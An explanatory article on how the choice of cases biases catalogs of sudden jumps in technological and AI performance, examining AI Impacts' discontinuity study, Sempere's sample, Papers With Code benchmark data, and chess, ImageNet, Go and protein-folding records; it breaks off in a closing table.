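# Selection bias in catalogs of sudden jumps in AI performance

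## What a catalog of jumps records and why its selection matters

A catalog of jumps is a collection of technological histories that researchers have searched for sudden leaps in performance, together with a count of the leaps they found. Some of the histories concern artificial intelligence (AI), such as the ratings of chess programs, and others concern ships, bridges or explosives. People cite the count as evidence in a long-running debate over how abruptly AI will advance. If performance almost never leaps far ahead of its trend, anyone who predicts a leap in AI needs a stronger reason than if such leaps are common.

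A catalog's count of jumps depends heavily on which technologies' histories it includes, because people tend to remember and suggest the technologies that jumped. Selection bias is the error that arises when the method of gathering cases makes them unrepresentative of the wider group. Anyone who builds or relies on a catalog has to ask how large that error is.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, published a much-discussed example, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and kept extending it until 2020. The group is interested in jumps because of their possible effects. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), it argued that a leap on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and would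 make sudden surprises more likely. A leap would also change what is worth studying, because forecasters can ask when present trends will reach human level if progress is steady, but do better to ask what warning there might be if a leap is likely.

Before anyone counted cases, people arguing over whether the AI transition will be sudden or gradual mostly traded examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden transition, points to nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and the Go program AlphaGo. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who thinks a gradual transition more likely, points to the Industrial Revolution, computers, ships and chess programs. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about their dispute, calls this "reference class tennis", an old nickname for answering one analogy with another.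 Collecting many cases and counting them does not solve the problem if the collectors choose cases for the same reason the debaters did, because a leap made them memorable.

### Measuring a jump in years

A catalog of jumps starts from a performance series, a set of dated measurements of how well machines do one task, such as the rating of the best chess program each year. Catalogs commonly keep only the best result so far, which turns the series into a record curve. A program from 2010 does not appear on the curve if a stronger one existed in 2008. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) defines the record after n attempts as max(x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁, x₂ and so on are the scores of successive attempts, and counts an attempt only if it beats everything before it. The standard data set in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that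 tracks AI progress, follows the same rule and contains only models that scored higher than every earlier release.

A single outlier or error can distort a curve made of maxima. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked electronic components through 1.74 million product listings. They took the 99th percentile of each year's products, excluded years with fewer than 40 usable values, and then took the running maximum of those yearly figures. A single mistyped listing has much less influence on the resulting curve.

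Record curves rise in steps even when nothing unusual is happening. Yin and Wang examined nine kinds of research and competition, including superconductors, Formula 1 and 385 AI tasks, and found that in all nine, long stretches without a record were followed by several records close together. Anyone who looks for jumps by eye will see them in nearly every such curve, so a catalog needs a rule for distinguishing a jump from an ordinary step.

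AI Impacts measures how many years early a result arrived, and calls an early arrival a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a worked example. The last measurement, five years ago, was 600 units, and performance had been rising by 2 units a year. Now a new development reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, and at 2 units a year that is 100 years of progress. Only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general:

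discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Subtracting the elapsed time keeps many of the ordinary steps in a record curve out of the catalog, because a long plateau followed by a catch-up does not count. Suppose the series had stayed at 600 for a century and then reached 800. The gain would still be worth 100 years of progress, but 100 years would have passed, so the discontinuity would be zero.

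Estimating the earlier rate takes some judgement. AI Impacts averages progress between the last point and an earlier point that the researcher picks, and usually treats the trend as either a straight line or exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. The choice of trend changes the size of the discontinuity. At 600 units, a rise of 2 units a year is a third of one percent. Growing at that percentage, the series would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to about 81.

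AI Impacts then calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so the imaginary development above falls just short of large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend, since a point can lie far ahead of a best-guess trend line just because the guess was bad. The group's series for book production in Western Europe has one value every fifty or hundred years between 600 and 1800. Five of its points are more than ten years ahead of trend, four of them by more than a hundred years. With measurements so far apart, the trend could easily be off by a century, and the researchers judged none of the five robust.

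The faster a field already moves, the larger a jump must be to count as a given number of years of progress, and this will affect anyone who applies the method to AI. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when, in 1987, a new compound raised it by roughly 58 kelvin, a 140-year discontinuity. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At that later pace, the same jump would count as about nine years and would not be classed as substantial.

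AI is now in a period of fast progress. Epoch AI reports that its Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. The rate for models without that ability is 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity would require a single jump of more than 140 points. The record rose by about 10 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 the following April. People who follow AI closely therefore argue over jumps worth months of progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, would show six months of progress in two months on a measure of how long a task a model can finish. In AI Impacts'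 terms that is a discontinuity of four months, one-thirtieth of the threshold. A catalog of recent AI that kept the ten-year threshold would be almost empty and tell readers little. M'Hamdi and Jeong avoid this problem by setting a threshold on the size of the gain. They define an advance as an improvement of more than about 26 percent between one usable year and the next.

The measure also misses changes in the rate of progress. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. Yet AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity when it compared each record with a single straight trend. It found four, the largest of them 25 years, only after dividing the history into several straight lines. Epoch AI's study of recent models found that, on three of its four measures of AI capability, reasoning models brought both a one-off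 jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The steeper trend soon matters more than the jump, but a list of discontinuities doesn't record it.

### The AI Impacts investigation

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo did most of the work on the AI Impacts catalog. They wanted to know how common large discontinuities are and what circumstances go with them, so that they could use the past frequency as a starting estimate for AI and adjust it with more specific evidence.

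They first gathered about ninety suggested jumps by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for examples, taking suggestions from people they knew, and searching Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for something measurable with a usable history. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they could measure the weight of cotton that one person could gin in a day, or the cost of ginning a dollar's worth. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data, and at the end of 2019 there were around fifty they had not started or finished examining.

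The catalog covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, building height, the brightness of artificial light, transatlantic travel and deaths from syphilis. More than half of the trends contained at least one substantial discontinuity.

| | Substantial (10 years or more) | Large (100 years or more) | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
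| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events, since one event can disturb several trends. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, counts twice, once for passenger speed and once for military payload speed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that were both large and robust. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons, whose energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives.

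The most often repeated figure, 32 percent, is the share of these trends that had a large, robust discontinuity at some point in the period the group examined, which for some trends was thousands of years. On average, only 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, and a trend contained about one per thousand years. Even before accounting for selection, something like the 1.4 percent is the better guide to whether the next record on an AI test will be a large jump.

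The mixture of trends matters too. Sixteen of the 38 were what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the whole point of the product. Thirteen of those sixteen had a substantial discontinuity. Six other trends were closer to a product's main purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Two of those six had a substantial discontinuity, and none had a large one. A chess program's rating seems closer to the second group than to the first. Six trends are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a different mixture would have produced a different headline result.

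Only two of the areas, chess and image recognition, were AI, and neither departed from its trend by more than ten years. The largest departure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* is four years, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest three to six years ahead of a very short trend. So the 32 percent comes entirely from technologies other than AI, and applying it to AI requires assuming that AI resembles them.

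The researchers tried to pick technologies and measures that contained jumps, and they warned that the collection was probably "heavily skewed" towards large ones. They wrote that their result could serve as a "loose upper bound" on how frequent discontinuities are in similar technological trends.

### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they show the very thing whose frequency one wants to estimate. A plumber makes this mistake if he judges the state of a town's pipes from the houses he visits. Suppose 50 of the town's 1,000 houses, or 5 percent, have a leak. He visits 40 of the leaking houses because their owners call him, and 38 of the dry ones to service a boiler. Since 40 of his 78 houses leak, he concludes that about half the houses in town do. He counted correctly and every leak he recorded is real, but a leaking house had an 80 percent chance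 of a visit and a dry house had a 4 percent chance, so leaking houses were twenty times as likely to be in his records.

This ratio of chances is called the inclusion ratio. A plumber who knew his inclusion ratio could use it to calculate the true figure from his notebook. AI Impacts does not know its inclusion ratio, because nobody has a list of the trends that no one suggested.

Adding entries collected in the same way does not correct a skewed catalog, just as more visits of the same kind would not have helped the plumber. People overlook this when they praise a catalog for its size. Another ninety suggestions, gathered by asking the same sort of people the same sort of question, would make the 32 percent more precise but no less skewed.

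A catalog of jumps is still useful for some purposes. It shows how large jumps can be and where they can occur. AI Impacts said it wanted to see roughly how easy large discontinuities are to find and to learn about the situations in which they arise. Searching specifically for jumps is an efficient way to find examples, but learning which situations favour them also requires trends without jumps for comparison. The eighteen trends with no substantial discontinuity help with this, although most of them were also included because somebody suspected a jump.

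The number of jumps in a catalog can depend heavily on how its compilers search for them. In 2018, AI Impacts described discontinuities of more than ten years as rare and said it had verified around five. By April 2020 it listed 63 events. The count rose because the group had looked in more places, not because technology had suddenly advanced between the two dates. The group also calculated a discontinuity at every point, which caught many that nobody would have noticed on a graph.

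A comment from the AI Impacts side explains the 32 percent figure in the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, in which the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried a less selective sample, taken from a Wikipedia list. People first suggest technologies they think may have jumped, and the researchers keep those that survive a quick look. The researchers then gather data on these strong candidates and keep the ones more than ten years ahead of trend. Finally, they keep only the jumps that are large and do not depend much on method. The 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that passed these last two steps, so it excludes technologies that nobody suggested or that failed the quick look.

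That is a good reason to read the figure as an upper bound, though catalogs may also undercount jumps. AI Impacts noted that it followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed discontinuities outside it. Sempere objects to the word "robust", which in his view filters out real jumps that happen to have left poor records. His example is the fall in book prices after printing came to Europe, which AI Impacts did not rate as a large, robust discontinuity because the longer price trend was too ambiguous. The disagreement is hard to settle because a missing record and a missing jump look much the same two centuries later. The funnel discards trends that nobody suspected of containing a jump, which are probably smoother than average, so leaving them out raises the figure. It also discards trends with bad data, but these may not be smoother, and leaving them out could raise or lower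 the figure. The first omission looks much larger, so the figure is probably still a rough upper bound.

### Choices that move the count after selection

Even with a perfectly representative set of trends, the count would still depend on the decisions the researcher makes about each one.

- Several measures usually fit one technology, and nuclear weapons, thousands of years ahead in energy for their weight, were not clearly ahead at all in cost.
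- The assumed shape of the trend can make or unmake a jump: the steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of its time if ships grow exponentially, and 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth follows the steeper curve that also fits the record.
- A researcher who starts the trend in a slow early period gets a low rate, and a low rate enlarges every later discontinuity.
- AI Impacts generally waits for two fast points in a row before accepting a faster trend, so a second leap soon after a first is set against the old, slow rate.
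- Lost records can merge many small steps into one big one, which may be why two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 look like leaps of more than a thousand years.
- Any point with fewer than two earlier measurements has no trend to beat, so a field that leaps at its very beginning escapes the count.
- Raising the threshold from ten years to a hundred lowers the share of trends with a discontinuity from 53 percent to 39.
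- The judgement of robustness, which another researcher might make differently, cuts the 39 large discontinuities to 14.
- In AI, a leap past human level depends on the human baseline, meaning which people took the test and under what conditions.
- A new AI method can look like a leap because its authors tested it against a weak comparison method, when better existing techniques were available.

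## Choosing the pool of series to search

The candidate pool is all the series that could have entered a catalog, including those that nobody proposed. A mistake in choosing it is harder to repair afterwards than a mistake in handling series already collected. If a researcher can list the pool, she can count the series she left out and identify the denominator for her percentages. Otherwise, her percentages describe only the series that happened to reach her. Researchers have looked for series by asking people for examples, using a list compiled for another purpose, or using an entire database of AI results.

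### Asking for suggestions

AI Impacts found candidates mostly by asking people for examples. It also searched for images of abrupt graphs, which selected directly on the outcome because a searcher would notice only graphs that showed a jump. Image searches favor technologies that somebody has already plotted, so they leave out fields with patchy records, even those that advanced suddenly.

AI Impacts avoided measuring anything that would contain jumps for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street or the number of live fish in Times Square. It also left out near-copies of measures it already knew about. For example, explosive power per gram jumped in 1945, and explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb presumably did too.

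Anyone building a catalog needs some rule of that last kind. People can invent measures without limit, so nobody could count all performance series, and near-copies of one measure would let a single event fill the catalog. Some related measures got in anyway. According to Grace, four of the ten events that were both large and robust came from three trends in how fast people, weapons or messages could cross the Atlantic.

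The funnel that the AI Impacts commenter described has five levels, and the catalog's own counts fit into it like this:

1. All technologies: no count exists.
2. Suggestions: about ninety.
3. Strong candidates after a quick check: the 38 trends.
4. Trends with a substantial discontinuity: 20.
5. Trends with a large, robust one: 12.

The 32 percent is 12 divided by 38, and the 38 trends are counted at level 3, after two filters. If they came from a pool of 400 and happened to include every large, robust jump in it, the share for the pool would be 3 percent. The real share would be hard to calculate even with a count for the top level, because the units change between levels. People suggested technologies, events and trends, and the researchers often collected several trends for one suggestion, so ninety suggestions and 38 trends are counts of different things.

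How much the suggestions skewed the pool is unclear. Grace wrote that she had at first thought discontinuities were scarce, because the ones people suggested so often turned out not to be discontinuous. Somebody proposed breech-loading rifles, for instance, but other guns of the time seem to have fired about as fast. The group looked at syphilis because of penicillin and found no discontinuity in American cases or deaths. Meanwhile it found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking, and Grace concluded that its deliberate efforts to find them "just weren't very effective". If people are poor at guessing which technologies jumped, their suggestions are closer to a random draw than the group's own warnings imply, and the 32 percent is less inflated. This is probably the best argument for taking the figure nearly at face value. But a failed suggestion still comes from a field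 that somebody thought dramatic, and such fields may contain more jumps of other kinds.

A skewed pool can also bias later studies that reuse its cases. When Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts later looked for patterns in how major technologies first appeared, a reader objected that his cases drew heavily on the discontinuities project. Korzekwa called this "basically right" because his sample leaned towards technologies with a clear first version, though he pointed out that it included penicillin and the Haber process (which makes ammonia for fertiliser), neither of which was a discontinuity.

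### Borrowing a list made for another purpose

Nuño Sempere, whose Wikipedia sample prompted the funnel comment, had worked on jumps before, and Grace thanks him for a detailed study of ship sizes and round-the-world sailing times. He admitted that some of his earlier research, like AI Impacts', had gone looking for discontinuities. For the new sample, he took fifty technologies from a list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a sudden jump.

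He thought that 19 of the fifty had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. The row-by-row notes that Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, made public also grade each suspected jump by size:

| Was there a discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably not | – | – | – | 18 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 11 | 50 |

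Twelve big jumps in fifty technologies is 24 percent, or 22 percent without the transistor, which is only a "maybe". Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass as large and robust if investigated as thoroughly as AI Impacts had investigated its trends. That would leave about four, or 8 percent, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

The two studies are more consistent than that gap suggests. The AI Impacts commenter pointed out that Sempere's quick reading resembles the funnel's quick check, so his 24 percent roughly estimates the share of all technologies that would reach level 3. AI Impacts found that 32 percent of the technologies at level 3 reached level 5. Multiplying the two gives about 8 percent for the whole funnel, and applying Sempere's guess of a third to his 24 percent gives the same result.

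Borrowing a list is useful because it brings in cases that no enthusiast for sudden progress would propose. Sempere's fifty cases include roller coasters, condoms, hearing aids and perpetual motion machines. A borrowed list still leaves out technologies that have no written history of their own, many of which probably failed. Sempere warned that the list's editors might favour the English-speaking world and whatever came easily to mind, and he noted in his entry on wind power a bias against old, poorly described technology from outside Europe.

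A neutral list does not prevent bias in judging its entries. Popular histories dwell on breakthroughs and inventors, so a reader who works from them will probably see more leaps than a graph would show. Sempere suspected that his own interest in discontinuities had a similar effect, and suggested pooling many people's assessments. He described the fields of chromatography and bladed weapons as "pretty unknown to me". He also had doubts about some of his negative judgments. Seven of his 18 "probably not" entries allow for a possible exception, such as the automatic switchboard for telephones or jet engines for internal combustion.

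Sempere also used different measures for different technologies. He recorded a jump in production speed for Ford's car, in price for aluminium, and in efficiency for the diesel car. A technology that can be measured in several ways has more chances to show a jump, which raises the count. AI Impacts also often measured several trends for one technology, but it named each one and reported the smooth trends alongside the jumps. For three of his twelve big cases (nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA), Sempere placed the jump at the beginning of the technology. AI Impacts' method misses such jumps, and it could handle nuclear weapons only because AI Impacts treated them as the latest entry in a long series of explosives.

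Sempere had a good reason for accepting this looseness. He wanted to estimate how often all technologies jump, and a study that requires numerical data will estimate this only for technologies that have been measured.

Some of Sempere's quick judgements can be checked, because AI Impacts had itself investigated eight of his fifty technologies. He had rated seven of them big and the eighth a medium "maybe". AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, so three of the seven big ratings held up. Sempere replied that this was about what one would expect if the true rate were 32 percent, since eight cases would then produce exactly two confirmations 28 percent of the time and exactly three 27 percent of the time.

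That is fair, but it is a weak test. Three confirmations in seven cases give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 82 percent. Applied to Sempere's twelve big jumps, that means between one and ten real ones, or 2 to 20 percent of his fifty technologies. The overlap also gives no evidence about jumps he missed, because it included no technology that he had marked "probably not".

The commenter also objected that the categories differ in size, since "robotics" covers a great many technologies and "condoms" very few. If a category contains k separate series and each has a chance p of a jump, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 2 percent, a category of one series has a 2 percent chance and a category of twenty has a 33 percent chance. A list full of broad categories would therefore make jumps look common even if they were rare in individual series.

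Sempere tested this by classing 21 of his fifty categories as broad and 29 as less broad. Big jumps appeared in 24 percent of each group, and medium jumps in 29 percent of the broad group and 10 percent of the less broad one. He suggested that a broad field offers more places for a breakthrough, but that each breakthrough moves the whole field less.

The test doesn't settle much, because the groups are small and Sempere sorted the technologies by intuition after he had rated the jumps. He also put candle making and rockets in the less broad group, although in his notes he had called candle making "too general a category" and complained that "rocket" covers both fire arrows and spacecraft. Moving those two would change the figures to 26 percent for the broad group and 22 percent for the other, which is still no real difference.

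The same difficulty arises with AI, which a catalog could enter as one broad technology or as hundreds of separate tests. The commenter thought the broad reading might be better, because the jumps Sempere had in mind were advances that changed a whole field. But he doubted that this was the right question for people worried about AI safety, since a leap in diagnosing cancer should worry them less than a leap in predicting geopolitics. Sempere raised his estimate from roughly 10 percent for a typical technology to about 30 percent for AI, and admitted that he had no principled basis for the increase. Most of his final estimate came from that adjustment, not from the fifty cases.

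### Taking a whole repository

Papers With Code was a website that collected results from AI research papers and ranked them on a leaderboard for each benchmark (a standard test with fixed data and scoring). It looks like an ideal pool for a catalog of AI jumps, because a benchmark didn't need a dramatic history to get a page.

For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues used a copy of the database exported in July 2022. They kept 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks in computer vision and natural language processing, and left out areas such as game playing. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51 percent, had results from three or more different dates. To judge the shape of a record curve, the researchers required at least five successive records spread over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks, about 17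 percent of the total, qualified.

Since some benchmarks use more than one scoring measure, the 654 benchmarks yielded 1,079 curves. A program sorted the curves by shape into three clusters. In 460 curves the record grew fairly continuously, and in 378 it rose early and then levelled off. The other 241, or 22 percent, stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply, a pattern that Ott and colleagues call stagnation followed by a burst.

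That 22 percent is not directly comparable with Sempere's 24 percent or AI Impacts' 32 percent, because it measures bursts, which differ from discontinuities. The researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before sorting, so a benchmark that rose from 90.1 to 90.4 percent could have the same shape as one that rose from 10 to 90. A burst can also be a catch-up after a plateau, which AI Impacts' measure does not count.

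Nor are the 241 bursts 241 separate events. One new model can raise the record on dozens of benchmarks, and on some of them by more than one measure. In their map of language benchmarks, Ott and colleagues saw a slight clustering of large gains around 2018 and 2019, which they suggest may reflect a general boost in what AI could do with language. For that map they measured each new record as a share of the series' whole improvement:

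relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

If a benchmark's successive records are 50, 60 and 80, the two steps are worth a third and two thirds of the total gain. If a later model scores 100, the same steps shrink to a fifth and two fifths. A catalog of jumps needs a measure that doesn't change when new results come in. Ott and colleagues needed to compare activity across thousands of benchmarks whose minimum and maximum scores are unknown, and the measure works for that. They say that their study is mainly about how researchers use benchmarks, not about gains in ability.

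Requiring at least five records is sensible for drawing a curve, but it may select on the outcome. If the best system on a benchmark scores 30 percent and the next one scores 95, researchers may move on to something harder. The benchmark is then excluded because it has only two records, despite its 65-point jump. A sudden gain can also draw people to a neglected benchmark, where they add the records that bring it up to five. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but someone could find out by reading through a random sample of the 3,111 benchmarks that failed the requirement.

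In the full database, the most-used 10 percent of language data sets appeared in as many papers as all the others together, as did the most-used 5 percent in computer vision. Benchmarks with five records are therefore likely to be the popular ones, and a result about them may not hold for the less-used majority.

Papers With Code was incomplete even for the benchmarks it included. Ott and colleagues picked twenty data sets at random, ten from each field, and collected the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 of the citing papers and found that 14 had set a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in the whole collection. The database held records from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate.

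The coverage estimate is extrapolated from only fourteen papers. The researchers chose their sample size for a margin of error of five percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8 percent they were trying to estimate. Allowing for sampling error, the true coverage could be anywhere from about a fifth to a little over a half. Even at the top of that range many records are missing, and probably not at random. Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which most of the omitted papers had few citations.

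Missing records do limited harm to a steady series. If performance rises by a point a year and two records in a row are missing, the next one appears as a gain of three points after three years, and the discontinuity is still zero. Missing records do more harm when progress is speeding up, because a gap can hide the early stages of the faster trend, and the first record after the gap then looks like a jump from the old trend.

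### What happened to Papers With Code

Nobody can repeat the exercise on a live version of the same database, because Meta, which had acquired Papers With Code, shut it down on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. CodeSOTA offers rival leaderboards and so has an interest in the story, but *papers with code*, an article from the online-course company Coursera, gives the same month. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. A frozen archive of the data survives.

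The frozen archive's advantage over a live site is that everyone building a catalog starts from the same pool, and nobody can add a benchmark in response to an exciting new result. Its drawback is that it contains nothing after mid-2025.

Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a revival of Papers with Code in May 2026. A week later, he counted about 3,000 results and was gradually adding more, starting with the models in Hugging Face's software library (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results. On Hacker News, he explained that he had so far included only "high-impact papers for which I know they're SOTA", meaning state of the art (nielz_r, *Reviving Papers with Code*).

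Starting with recent, prominent models is reasonable for a new benchmark website, but it makes the site's database a poor pool to search for jumps. If the database includes the current record holder but omits the smaller records just before it, the newest model will seem to leap from a much older score. Benchmarks that no prominent model has recently topped may be missing. Anyone building a catalog from such a site would have to check each series against older sources before calling anything a jump.

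Hugging Face also hosts leaderboards for benchmarks that it supports directly. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge and Jibbscript, 2026) describes running six open models on one of them, Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam. Each task on such benchmarks is a whole project that may require a model to use tools tens or hundreds of times. Benchmarks that take this much work to run will probably collect fewer results than the old image and text benchmarks did, and fewer of them will reach five records.

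Model makers supply the scores on these official leaderboards by uploading them to their own pages. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports an audit of 1,108 entries on 44 of the boards by VIDRAFT, which makes a competing model. None of the entries was marked as verified, including those on eleven boards that VIDRAFT's own model led. An unverified score may be correct, but an inflated one stays on a record curve until a higher score beats it, and it makes the next gain look smaller.

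### Writing down the pool first

Anyone building a catalog should write a dated description of the pool before looking at any curve. The description should include the source of the series, what counts as one entry, how much data an entry needs, and how to choose among the entries if there are too many to examine. The finished catalog should report how many entries dropped out at each step.

A researcher who wants fifty usable AI series from the frozen Papers With Code archive could first write down her rules for inclusion. Each entry is one benchmark, scored by the measure its creators used, and it needs five records over at least a year. About 17 percent of Ott and colleagues' benchmarks met the record requirement, so she should expect to draw about 290 at random. She would publish how many she drew and how many she kept, and read a sample of the 240 rejects to see how many ended because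 a single jump nearly solved the benchmark. If five of the fifty series contain a discontinuity, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3 to 22 percent, which is wide but applies to a pool that other people can inspect.

A researcher has to choose the settings before seeing the curves because most settings have several defensible values. Ott and colleagues would have had 1,935 benchmarks instead of 654 if they had required results from three dates. Sempere's sample of fifty rows gives 24, 22 or 8 percent depending on how strictly one reads it. A researcher who has already seen the curves knows which setting will produce the answer she expected and may lean towards it without meaning to.

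People will keep sending a researcher striking examples after she has fixed the pool. She can list these separately and study them to learn what large jumps look like, but she should leave them out of the percentage of series that jumped. It also helps to mark any series in her random draw that someone had independently suggested. If the suggested series jumped much more often than the others, the difference is a first measurement of how much a catalog built only from suggestions would overstate the frequency of jumps.

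## Checking whether a series was famous before it jumped

Comparing suggested series with randomly drawn ones requires a random sample, but a person judging a finished catalog has only the series that were included. She can still ask whether each series would have been included if it had not jumped. If not, the series provides little evidence about how often jumps happen.

### Three questions for each series

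1. When did somebody begin to record results regularly?
2. When did the jump come?
3. Would the series be in the catalog if the jump had not happened?

The date in the first question is easy to get wrong because the earliest point on a curve is often much older than the curve itself. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first published its series on how long a task a model can finish. The graph begins with a model from 2019 because the researchers went back and tested old models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on that measure accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, five months before METR published the series. The acceleration may be real, but the people who chose the tasks already knew roughly how good the newest models were, so a careful researcher would enter 2025 as the start of tracking.

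The third question is about something that didn't happen, and the best evidence is a list that someone wrote before the jump. Katja Grace's December 2013 report on algorithmic progress in six areas covered both chess and Go. AlphaGo did not beat a professional player until October 2015, so it can't be why she included Go.

Where no older list exists, the title of the catalog's own entry may show whether the series was included because it jumped. AI Impacts titled one of its two AI pages "Historic trends in chess AI" and the other "Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition". Someone could have written the chess page however chess programs had progressed, but the image recognition page exists because of AlexNet.

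### Chess, ImageNet, Go and protein structure

Chess has the best records of the four. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their ratings, and AI Impacts used the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest discontinuity, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008 and was partly due to a change in the test. That year the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that kept the same hardware also jumped, so Rybka was a real advance. But the Swedish jump was larger than theirs by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time.

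Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov, the most famous event in computer chess, isn't in this series because the Swedish list rates programs that run on ordinary computers, and IBM built Deep Blue as a special machine. A catalog of famous events would include Deep Blue, while one made from rating lists would show a nearly straight line.

ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures, was released in 2009, and its annual contest began in 2010. A program gets five guesses at what each picture shows, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. The best entry had an error of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet lowered the best error to 16.4 percent.

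The earlier trend therefore consists of a single interval, in which the error fell 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet's 9.4-point fall would have taken 3.9 years at that rate but took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. AI Impacts also measured progress using the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error, because cutting the error from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. Those measures put AlexNet four and six years ahead, respectively.

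Researchers were tracking image recognition before the ImageNet contest began. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* notes that a similar contest, Pascal VOC, ran from 2005. A researcher who had chosen to follow image recognition before 2012 would probably have used Pascal VOC, and would have had seven years of results on different pictures from ImageNet's.

In a 2021 written discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano said that Go has no records as detailed as the Swedish chess list, and that far less effort had gone into Go programs than into chess programs. As far as anyone could tell from the scattered results, Go programs had improved fairly steadily from 1980 until AlphaGo. Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of that trend.

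Proteins are chains that fold into particular shapes, and predicting the shape from the chain is an old problem in biology. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP, held every two years, have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in about the right place. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or below for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

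Both results equal a great many years of progress at the near-zero pace before 2018. But scores rose by nearly ten points a year between 2016 and 2018, and at that pace AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points would have taken about three years. It took two, so AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead.

CASP, a protein structure prediction competition, had 24 years of history before it jumped, and nobody designed its scoring to favor AlphaFold. But few people who follow AI would have proposed it for a catalog of AI progress in 2015. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey of the field, came out a few months after AlphaFold 2's result and titled its section on the subject "AlphaFold and Protein Folding". RNA structure prediction, a neighbouring problem on which deep learning at first lost to older methods, is much less famous.

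| Series | Regular tracking began | Jump | Size | Listed without the jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 1984 | 2008 | 4 years, partly from new hardware | Yes, on Grace's 2013 list |
| ImageNet | 2010 (Pascal VOC: 2005) | 2012 | 3 to 6 years | Doubtful |
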